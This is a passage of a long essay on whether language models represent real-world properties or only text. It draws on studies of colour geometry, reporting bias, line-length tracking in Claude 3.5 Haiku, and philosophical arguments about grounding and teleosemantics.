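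Alignment with CIELAB was weak, between 0.0 and 0.2 across the layers on the main data. It was highest in the first few layers and fell by about 80 per cent by the last. Comparing the same colours described in different languages gave much higher scores, between 0.15 and 0.7. These scores also fell, from 0.56–0.71 before the first layer to 0.29–0.56 at the end. In PaliGemma 2 they fell from 0.56 to 0.34, so training on images did not preserve the agreement between languages. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) studied colour, pitch, emotion and taste layer by layer, and also concluded that the geometry appears in some layers and then fades.

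Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared between languages, but not a geometry of colour perception. The gap between the two ranges probably makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because the alignment score tends to be higher for smaller samples. When the researchers used only 122 English descriptions, the scores at the last layer were roughly two to three times those from a sample of up to 1,000. Comparisons between languages can use only colours that both languages describe, and one of the ten languages, Portuguese, had only 164 descriptions. Some of the higher agreement between languages may therefore come from smaller samples.

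The weak match with CIELAB may depend heavily on shared words. Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic terms anchor a description to a region of perceptual space. But "bright green" and "dark green" share a token, which makes their averaged activations similar regardless of how the model represents green. In the sample of 122 descriptions, alignment for Llama, Mistral and Qwen was highest before the first layer, where each description is just the average of its static token vectors. Repeating the analysis on pairs of descriptions with no words in common would show how much of the match depends on shared words.

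### Accurate classification from a poorly matching layout

Despite the weak alignment, a linear probe on Mistral 7B's sixth layer sorted colours into warm and cool with 96.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were 95.0 and 90.8 per cent.

The two results are compatible because a probe can use only a few of the activations, while the alignment score uses all of them. Suppose each description has 25 numbers, each either +1 or −1. The first is +1 for warm colours and −1 for cool ones, and the other 24 record unrelated matters, such as whether the description mentions food. A probe that reads only the first number always classifies warmth correctly. But the squared distance between two descriptions depends on the differences in all 25 numbers. If the numbers are independent, each contributes equally to the variation in squared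 distance, so warmth accounts for 1/25 of it. The correlation between squared distance and a difference in warmth is then √(1/25), or 0.2.

The part of the activations that concerns colour may also be coarse. Suppose six hues are evenly spaced around a circle, and a model puts three neighbouring hues at one point and the other three at another. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly, but the model's distances would have a correlation of only 0.51 with distances around the circle, because the model would not distinguish hues within a group. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar loss in language models, whose vectors recover the boundaries between human categories but lose finer distinctions that people make. Training on images does not necessarily prevent this. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found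 that hues formed a loop in a model trained on images and text, but that the shades English speakers call green were bunched together.

Loyola and colleagues argue that alignment predicts how well a probe will do. In Llama 3.1, alignment and probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 across layers for one task and one set of descriptions, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant. They also say that Mistral's accuracy peaked at the same layer as its alignment, although in their own comparisons its alignment was highest before the first layer.

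Sorting colours into warm and cool is a very easy task for the discrimination test, because a model could pass without representing any difference between orange and pink, which are both warm. The same problem arose in Othello, where a network could predict every legal next move without telling two boards apart.

### Evidence of a closer match

Some results are more favourable to the models. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, fed colour names into an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. When they kept the three directions in which the vectors varied most, the colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. Word counts can produce such loops, as the circle of months showed.

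Modell and colleagues explain how the loop could preserve distances even though it was stretched and bent. If the similarity of two vectors depends only on how far apart their colours are on the wheel, at least for close neighbours, then the length of any path along the loop is proportional to the distance around the wheel. The straight-line distance between two remote colours may not be, because the loop bends through many dimensions. Loyola and colleagues' alignment score compares straight-line distances, so it could miss such an orderly layout.

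However, Modell and colleagues made the task easier by removing most pale and greyish colours, and names that mainly referred to fruits or gemstones. The remaining colours varied mostly in hue. CIELAB also includes lightness and strength of colour, so a model could place hues in the right order and still fit CIELAB badly.

CIELAB is also an imperfect guide to human judgement. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same colours, written as six-character codes. They compared each model's ratings with the human ones using a simple correlation. They also removed the colour labels and searched for the best way to match the colours using only their distances from one another,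 which shows whether the two arrangements of colours agree in detail.

| Source of the distances | Correlation with people | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would pair about 1 per cent of the colours correctly. CIELAB did barely better, so a model could agree closely with people and still align imperfectly with CIELAB. GPT-4's match was far closer than that of 257 people with red-green colour blindness, whose layout matched only 7.5 per cent of colours to those of people with typical vision.

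The result doesn't show that text alone can produce such a match. A colour code states the amounts of red, green and blue light, so it gives a model much more information than a colour name does. GPT-4 may also have learned from images. GPT-3.5 is the better test of text-only learning, but its ratings correlated with people's only about as well as distances calculated directly from the RGB codes. The ratings are also outputs, and a model can give good answers without encoding colours in a human-like layout.

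### Yellow bananas and green ones

These comparisons do not show whether models represent the colours themselves or only the text about them, because people use similar words for colours that look similar. Reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers already know and mention what is unusual, makes it possible to separate the two. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe".

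In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. A model that followed these counts would predict that bananas are usually green. The researchers asked people how often each of 521 objects has each of 11 colours. They compared the answers with the counts and with the predictions of 14 text-only models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the best model of each type had an average correlation of 0.40 with people's answers and 0.63 with the counts. RoBERTa chose the most typical colour 42.9 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for picking the most frequent colour in the books.

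In this dissociation test, the models' outputs followed the text, but their activations contained somewhat more accurate information. Paik and colleagues trained a small network to predict people's answers from RoBERTa's activations. For objects left out of its training, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with people's answers. The same method gave 0.64 with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

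Larger models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the same objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). The table gives results for objects with one typical colour, with five examples in the prompt.

| Model | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, about 6.7 billion parameters | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
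| GPT-3, about 175 billion | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The largest models agreed more with people than with the counts. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM model's errors and judged only one a clear mistake, the answer that picnic baskets are red. The models' accuracy depended on the form of the question, though. Without examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 was right 71.2 per cent of the time and the largest PaLM 53.0 per cent.

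This rules out the idea that large models just repeat the most common pairing of colour and object, but they could still be relying on other regularities in text. The counts covered only phrases of two or three words, and Liu and colleagues point out that longer passages may state an object's usual colour. Their prompt also asked about the colour of "most" bananas. People may seldom write "most bananas are green", even if they often write about green bananas, so a model sensitive to words like "most" could get the right answer from text. Such a model would be distinguishing general statements from remarks about particular bananas, which is much closer to knowing what the text means than counting word pairs is.

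Newer models are harder to use for this test because many of them also learn from images. Training on images does not entirely remove the bias, because captions also leave out the obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines this problem in models that learn from images and text, and concludes that making the models larger does not solve it.

A test on activations would be more direct. A researcher could train a probe to predict CIELAB coordinates from a model's activations for colour names, then apply it unchanged to the activations for "banana". Decoding yellow would indicate that the activations follow the fruit's usual colour, while decoding green would indicate that they follow the most common phrase. The test would work best with objects whose usual colour people almost never mention, so that the model could not have learned it from direct statements.

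### Colour knowledge in people blind from birth

People who have never seen also learn about colour largely through language. In 1978 Gloria Marmor gave people blind since early life the names of colours and asked them to judge how similar the colours were. Their judgements produced something like the colour wheel. Later studies found more variation among blind people than among sighted people, but Marmor's result shows that a person can learn colour similarities without seeing colours.

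Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects and gave similar explanations. Blind people had evidently learned why different kinds of thing have the colours they do, even where they had missed a particular fact that sighted people rarely state.

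An earlier study by Kim and colleagues (2019) suggests that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from other facts, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives, instead of relying mainly on memorised descriptions. Blind and sighted people disagreed more about the colours of animals than about their shape, size or texture, even though sighted people found colour the easiest of these to put into words.

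If people who are blind from birth can think about colours, a language model's lack of visual experience is not enough to rule out that its states are about colours. The comparison does not show that they are, because blind people can perceive the objects whose colours they learn about, for example by picking up a banana and asking what colour it is. Still, it suggests a better test than asking for typical colours. Researchers could check whether a model predicts that two samples of an unfamiliar mineral are more likely to share a colour than two unfamiliar gadgets of the same kind, and whether its activations reflect this difference before it answers.

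### Why similar colours are not constant colours

Even a perfect layout of colour words would not amount to colour constancy, the capacity to see a surface as having the same colour when the light on it changes. Constancy depends on separating the surface from the lighting. CIELAB leaves that task out, as its formula for lightness shows. Except for very dark colours,

L* = 116 · (Y / Yₙ)^(1/3) − 16

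where Y is the amount of light coming from the surface and Yₙ is the amount that a white surface would send under the same lighting. The grey surface in Balthazar's example always reflects half the light that falls on it, so Y / Yₙ is 0.5 and L* is 76 under any lighting. But if the lighting dimmed from 6 to 3 and one kept Yₙ at 6, L* would fall to 57. Someone using CIELAB supplies the correct Yₙ, whereas a visual system has to deal with the lighting using only the light that reaches it.

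When someone writes that a car is red, their visual system has usually already allowed for the evening sun or the street lamp. A model that places "red" near "orange" in every sentence has a stable record of how these colours are related, but it has not worked out an object's colour from evidence that changes with the lighting. Naming colours correctly in pictures is also an imperfect test of colour constancy, because the choice of word depends partly on the language model. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) kept the visual part of a system the same and changed the size of its language model. "Brown" made up 10 per cent of answers with the smallest language model and 3 per cent with one eight times as large.

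The nearest equivalent in text would be a description of how something looks under different lights that doesn't state its actual colour. A white shirt and a red shirt can't be told apart under a pure red lamp, because both look red. Under a pure green lamp, the white shirt looks green and the red one looks almost black. A text could therefore imply that a shirt is white by saying that the shop sells it only in white and red, and that it looked red under the red lamp and green under the green one. Another text about the same shop could also imply that the shirt is white by saying that it looked blue under a blue lamp and green under a green one, although these apparent colours are different.

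A researcher would fit a probe for CIELAB coordinates to plain statements about objects in daylight and then apply it unchanged to the shirt. The invariance test requires the decoded colour to be white for both texts. The discrimination test requires it to change to red when the only difference is that the shirt looked black under the green lamp. Vision scientists often measure partial constancy with an index that would also work here:

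constancy = 1 − b / a

where a is the distance between the surface's real colour and a colour the text says it appeared to have, and b is the distance between the real colour and the decoded one. White and a screen's pure red are about 115 apart in CIELAB. If the probe decoded a pale pink 29 away from white, the index would be about 0.75. A model that merely repeated the appearance described in the text would score 0.

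The studies of colour words did not include cases like this. A model could solve them using what physics textbooks say about coloured light, which would be inference from a description, as when a person solves the same puzzle in words. But the model would still have to work out one surface colour from several appearances, which arranging colour names by similarity does not require.

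## A model that tracks the length of a line of text

Emails, computer code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so anyone continuing such a text has to start a new line when the next word will not fit. A person can see how much room is left, but a language model receives each token as an ID number, which does not indicate how many characters the token contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how a language model still breaks lines in the right places, which requires it to track the number of characters in the current line. Line length is a property of the text itself, so the study contrasts with those on cities, dates and colours.

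The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku only text. Anthropic released the model in November 2024 with text input only and added image input in February 2025. Anthropic had said when announcing the model that image input would follow, so the training data may have included images. The study alone therefore can't show what a model learns from text alone, but other researchers have since found similar counts in text-only models.

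### Whether the next word fits

In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The count includes spaces:

| Word | element | with | atomic | number | 13, | also | called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters added | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Running count | 7 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 30 | 35 | 42 |

The next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline, the token that starts a new line. It gave the newline a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters and fits. The model therefore needs the running character count, the width limit and the length of a word it has not yet produced.

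### A running count on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at line limits from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on one of the earliest layers recovered the running count of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed about six dimensions, rather like the curve for years in Gemma. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts clearly apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take up 150 dimensions.

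The count comes from attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and each token's vector includes information about the token's length. Near the start of a line, several heads in the first layer put most of their weight on the last newline. Further along, they shift it to recent tokens. Once one of these heads stops attending to the newline, its output indicates about 40 characters by default, which is about right for eight tokens of ordinary length. The head adjusts this figure up if the recent tokens are long and down if they are short. The combined output of five such heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

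### Comparing the count with the width

The activations at each newline carry the length of the line that has just ended, on a similar curve. Other attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other to compare them. A simplified version with a circle shows why this works. Put the count c at an angle of ωc and the width w at an angle of ωw, where ω is the angle per character. If a head rotates the count forward by d characters, the match between the two is

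cos(ω(w − c − d))

This is largest when exactly d characters remain. At 2 degrees per character, a head with d = 8 gives 1 at the word "called", where 50 − 42 = 8 characters remain, and about 0.72 when 30 remain. The same head works for a width of 120, because the result depends only on the difference between the width and the count. If the counts lay on a straight line, the comparison would amount to multiplying c by w, and that product has no peak near the end of the line of text.

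In the simplified version, a single head with d = 11 gives the same result for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and one of the real boundary heads also has trouble distinguishing them. The model separates these cases by combining several heads with different offsets.

Later layers encode the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. With 8 characters remaining, and counting a space with each word, this gives 8 − 4 = 4 for "tin" and 8 − 9 = −1 for "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues built a simple classifier from this arrangement. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, it ranked them correctly 91 per cent of the time.

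### Altering the count and misleading it

When the researchers removed the directions that carry the count, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. They also replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" line. If a is the original activation and μ with a subscript is the average activation for a given count, the new activation is

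a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Changing c changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers altered only the six dimensions of the curve.

They then looked for inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a separator in programmers' records of code changes. In those records, it can make sense to count from "@@" instead of from the last newline. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or separators, and insertions that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it which of two pieces of text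 was shorter.

### The count in text-only models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing on models with public parameters, using lines of up to 150 characters. The four models in the table are text-only.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 |
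| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 |

The two Pythia models encode the count about equally well, but the larger one is far better at breaking lines. The GPT-2 models predicted fewer than 20 per cent of the breaks, although the largest has more parameters than Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from how much formatted text was in each model's training data.

These results are only correlations, but *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B uses its character count. Removing the three main directions that carry the count made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. The model's breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had seen only one to three earlier lines. Seeing more earlier lines helps the model judge the line width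 but does not make the current line easier to count, so many of the errors probably come from misjudging the width.

Another experiment by Todd and colleagues supports this explanation. Further training on line breaks reduced the average error to 4.6 characters. But when they copied just the improved count from the retrained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, which also accepts images, the curve is clearest in layers 18 to 22, but the directions relevant to the count affect predictions more strongly in the first few layers.

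### Applying the four tests

The invariance test requires the model to be in the same state whenever it is 42 characters into a line, whatever the words are and whether they make up seven tokens or fourteen. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to passing. One probe works across varied prose and many line widths, although probes for the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters. Some components that respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45 are also more active in wide text or near the end of a line, so the state is not completely independent of context.

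The boundary heads provide better evidence of invariance than the probe because they are part of the model, and they compare the count with the width whatever words make up the line. When a probe recovers a city's latitude, some of the geography may come from the probe rather than the model.

The model also does fairly well on the discrimination test. It should continue the sentence whether it is 20 or 30 characters into a 100-character line, but its activations differ between the two positions. Neighbouring counts such as 42 and 43 are harder to tell apart, although the difference becomes sharper over the first few layers.

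The dissociation test needs adjusting because line length is itself a fact about text. A researcher can test whether the model's state follows the true count or a simpler cue, such as the number of tokens. The heads' corrections for long and short tokens move the state towards the true count, so it does not just follow the number of tokens. In the text altered with "@@", the misleading cue has a strong effect, much as in the Ames room, where a usually reliable cue leads to an error in an unusual setting. A probe on the altered text would help test this explanation, which implies that the decoded count should be too low.

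Replacing the count changes the line break, so the model passes the use test. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism with much wider uses. They gave Llama-3.1-70B two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, followed by a third. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The same attention heads are active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and when the model writes a sentence with a set number of words. These heads seem to track how much remains before a target length, whether or not that length is the width of a line.

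### Constancy or calculation

Among the findings from general language models, the representation of line length comes closest to a constancy mechanism. Unlike a stored latitude, it changes with the current input, and misleading cues can explain its errors. Othello-GPT's representation of the board shares some of these features, but that network was built for a single game.

Like the Othello board, the count lacks the underdetermination that Burge considers essential to perception. If ℓ(t) is the number of characters in token t, the count after k tokens is

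C = ℓ(t₁) + ℓ(t₂) + … + ℓ(tₖ)

The model had to learn the lengths of the tokens, but once it has them, the tokens determine the length of the line. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr discuss a similar case, in which a fruit fly has to distinguish movement in the world from the effects of its own movement. It can do this using signals about how it is moving, without guessing at missing information. They note that Burge describes similar cases as "computation without representation". They also point out that psychologists do not count every kind of stability as constancy. For example, the perceived lightness of a surface stays the same when its shape changes, but this is not lightness constancy, because shape and lightness are not mixed together in the light reaching the eye.

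But Ganson and colleagues reject Burge's requirement. When both eyes point at an object, their angles are enough to calculate its distance, at least when it is close. Burge treats seeing distance in this way as a clear case of perception. If he is right, a system can represent something that its input fully determines, so the formula for C does not rule out representation.

The line count would still represent a property of text. It is a real example of the possibility Balthazar's objection raised, that a state can do well on invariance, discrimination and use without being about the world beyond the text.

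The line-length result does not imply that the decoded locations of cities are about text. Researchers can calculate and change the true line length for any passage, which makes the mechanism much easier to study than one for geography. Training also provides frequent feedback on line length, because every newline in wrapped text depends on it. The result is evidence against the idea that predicting tokens produces only loose associations between words, because here it produced a quantity that is not written in any token and a method for comparing it with another quantity.

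### Whether the layout lies beyond the tokens

One reply is that characters and lines are already distal for a language model, because its proximal input is tokens. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023), in *A blind spot for large language models*, argued that models cannot derive the physical form of language, such as the shapes of letters, from token order and co-occurrence. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) likewise concluded that models would remain unable to do some language tasks. The line count shows that a model can learn at least one aspect of written form. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, call tokens the "eye" of a language model, which suggests treating the line as what that eye sees.

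There is something to this. When a user types a line, the characters come first, and a program converts them into tokens. The line is therefore a particular thing that caused the present input, as Burge requires for perception and as Maputo usually is not. (When the model writes the line itself, the tokens come first.)

But a retinal image loses information about depth, whereas a sequence of tokens converts back into exactly one string of characters. The characters are the same text in another notation, so they are beyond the tokens only in a weak sense. The character count is not quite a visual property either, because "mmmm" is wider than "iiii" in most fonts, although both have four characters.

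The width limit is a better candidate for something beyond the text. In the "aluminum" example, the first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The second line has 47 characters and would have reached 55 with another word, so it does not narrow the range. "Aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52, but the text does not show whether it is. In ordinary documents, the limit depends on something outside the text, such as a setting in the writer's email program.

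Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines earlier lines into an estimate of the limit. The boundary heads might simply use the length of the previous line. But the researchers also found components that respond to how far short of the limit a line ended, which suggests that the model has some estimate of the limit apart from the length of any one line. A researcher could test which of the two the heads use with a passage in which a very long word forces one line to end early. If the state the heads use stayed near 50 after a line of 38 characters, it would be tracking the limit that shaped the text instead of the length of the previous line.

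## What would make the world, and not the text, the thing represented

A language model's count of the characters in a line has a kind of constancy and is useful to the model, but what it counts is still in the text. If a decoded latitude is about a city, something besides constancy and usefulness must make it so. Philosophers have looked for an explanation in the structure that a model's states share with the world, in how the model uses that structure, and in the training that produced it.

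### An octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text alone cannot connect a system to the world. Iwan Williams retells their argument in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and gradually learns which signals occur in similar contexts. It then breaks the cable, takes B's place and sends A the kind of replies B would have sent. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has no way of connecting A's signal for coconuts with the fruit A is referring to, and that a text-only model is in the same position.

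Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, relate the worry that text-only models represent only text to a problem that Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up each word, but will find only more Chinese words.

Williams points out that the octopus story is most persuasive if only causal or informational links to things can give a state its content. Even then, the octopus has some connection to coconuts, because they are among the causes of A's messages. But the connection is weak. People also talk about coconuts they ate last week, hope to find or read about in stories, so a message about coconuts is a poor indicator that one is nearby.

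Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. An octopus that worked out something about life on the islands might predict the signals better than one that only remembered which signals go together. Stipulating what signals the octopus receives does not settle what it could work out from them.

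### Matching one structure to another

Anders Søgaard argues, in reply to the octopus argument, that a system can learn how things are related without encountering any of them. The vectors for many words may be arranged in a way that matches how the things they stand for are related, even though the vector for "dog" does not resemble a dog.

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) supports this with research on translation. Suppose a model of English puts "dog" and "wolf" 1 unit apart, "dog" and "teapot" 4 apart, and "wolf" and "teapot" 5 apart. Suppose also that a separate model of German has the same distances between "Hund", "Wolf" and "Teekanne". Only one way of pairing the words preserves all three distances, and it is the correct translation. Researchers have used this principle to extract bilingual dictionaries without giving the program any example translations. Søgaard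 argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only grammar and the relations between words.

That step is questionable, because the matching requires only that the relations between words be similar in the two languages, and they will be if English and German speakers use their words in similar ways. Søgaard's conclusion is cautious, however. He distinguishes strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to some representation of the world, such as the states of a vision system, and claims that the evidence supports at least the weak kind.

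Philosophers have objected since the 1920s that structural matches are too easy to find, because almost any collection of things can be mapped onto any other of the same size. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance, so few mappings will fit. This answers the charge that the match is trivial, but a nontrivial match does not show that what the text describes is real. The vectors from an English and a German edition of *The Lord of the Rings* might match just as well, even though Minas Tirith is a fictional city.

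Søgaard therefore accepts a second source of reference, which philosophers associate with Saul Kripke. A person can refer to someone by name while knowing almost nothing about them, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since its first use. A language model might inherit the reference of "Maputo" in the same way, with or without an internal map. But Søgaard thinks this account is too permissive by itself, because it would also apply to a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. The account also covers only how words refer, so the word "Maputo" in a model's output could refer to the city even if the latitude decoded from its activations were a by-product of word associations.

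### Structure that a model uses

Williams starts from the problem that structural correspondences, mappings that preserve relations, are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would not represent asteroids. A language model's match to the world could also be a by-product of its match to how people use words, which is the textual reading.

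Most defenders of structural theories therefore require a system to exploit the correspondence. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where individual cells are most active in particular places and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal. If so, the rat succeeds because the pattern of connections matches the layout of its surroundings.

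Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the relations between the internal states. Nicholas Shea, whose theory Williams draws on, gives the colour of neurons as an example that fails this condition. Neurons differ slightly in shade, and their shades might happen to match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to them.

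There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) extracted a vector c from a model as it answered a question about the capital of Poland, then added it to the activations for other countries:

Poland + c → "Warsaw"

China + c → "Beijing"

Somalia + c → "Mogadishu"

Adding the offset had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and it often raised the right city in the model's ranking without making it the top answer. Still, the model seems to use one consistent relation between countries and capitals. Williams stresses that each relation needs its own test. A model that responds to this offset may not respond to the distances between cities that a decoded map contains.

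The second condition, success relevance, is that the system does better at its tasks the more closely its internal structure matches the thing it is supposed to represent. Whether a model meets this condition depends on what its tasks are, which raises the octopus problem again. A text-only model receives and produces only text, so it is not obvious that its success has anything to do with cities.

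### If Poland moved its capital

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard about it yet and nobody has retrained the model. When a user asks for the capital, the model still answers "Warsaw". This is now a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but the answer is as good as before if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

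To choose between these descriptions, Williams follows Shea in looking at what shaped the system's behaviour. A frog snaps at small black flying things because, in the past, such things were usually flies, which are nutritious. Catching a small black flying thing that is not food therefore counts as a failure.

For a language model, the corresponding history is its training. Training on next-token prediction makes likely continuations more probable, whether or not they are true. If most people wrote something false about Poland, this training would reinforce the falsehood as readily as a truth. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that this network scores highly. Williams concludes that a model trained only to predict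 the next token has the task of producing probable text, while one also trained on human feedback can have the task of producing true answers.

The task of predicting text does not determine which internal structure a model uses. A model that only predicts text might still rely on a correct map. To continue a passage about Poland by someone who was bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and then predict what that person would probably write. Or it might go directly from "Poland" to the city name that most often appears with it.

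### Strengthening two matches separately

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. It requires cases where the most common word pairs differ from the facts. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. In one condition, the researcher adjusts the model's activations so that their layout more closely matches the real pairs of countries and capitals. In the other, the researcher adjusts the layout to more closely match the most common word pairs. Strengthening the match that the model relies on should improve its performance more than strengthening the other, and weakening that match should harm its performance more.

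The measure of performance has to suit the training. For a model trained on human feedback, it is how many answers are true. For a model that only predicts text, it is the reduction in loss:

gain = log(probability of the actual next token after the change / probability before it)

Suppose the first adjustment raises the probability of "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" from 0.5 to 0.8. The gain is 0.47. Suppose the same adjustment also lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.3 in a travel diary where "Sydney" is the next word. The gain there is −0.29. The researcher therefore has to average over many kinds of text, not just questions about capitals.

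The closest existing experiment that Williams discusses is Chen and colleagues' editing of city coordinates in GPT-Neo. It changed only how well the coordinates matched the world, so its effect could not be compared with the effect of changing their match to the text. It also scored answers by whether they were true, although GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text. Heinzerling and Inui's edits to birth years and Modell's edits to release dates do not make this comparison either. In 2026, Millière and Buckner still described it as controversial whether general language models exploit correspondences to real-world structures.

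Even a clear result would depend on which text statistics the researcher chose for comparison, and word pairs are a crude choice. If the true map helped predict text more than word pairs did, the model might still be representing a richer textual pattern, because a structure that captured everything about how people continue sentences would help at least as much as the map. But this explanation is less convincing if the richer pattern has to agree with geography wherever simpler associations do not. The shortest description of the pattern may then be the geography itself, just as the time of year was the shortest explanation of the associations between months and seasonal words.

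### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, rely more directly on training history. They apply a teleological theory to referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. Such theories hold that what a representation is about depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and that these functions usually come from a process of selection (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore require that the state carry information about something in the world, and that training selected the state because it carries that information.

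Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. A language model learns about uranium in a similarly indirect way. In a later post on the Brains Blog, however, the two philosophers acknowledge that a text-only model learns about everything this way, whereas people also have direct contact with many things.

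The second condition is harder, and their main argument for it appeals to training on preferences. They describe a simple case in which judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. A common method, direct preference optimization, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(b) / p₀(b)) ] )

where a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, p₀ is the probability the model gave an answer before this stage, p is the probability it gives now, β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of a and halving that of b reduces the loss to 0.22. If an accurate internal state about Poland helps the model favour the true answer, training will tend to preserve that state. Coelho Mollo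 and Millière conclude that the state acquires the function of carrying information about Poland, and that it misrepresents Poland when it is wrong.

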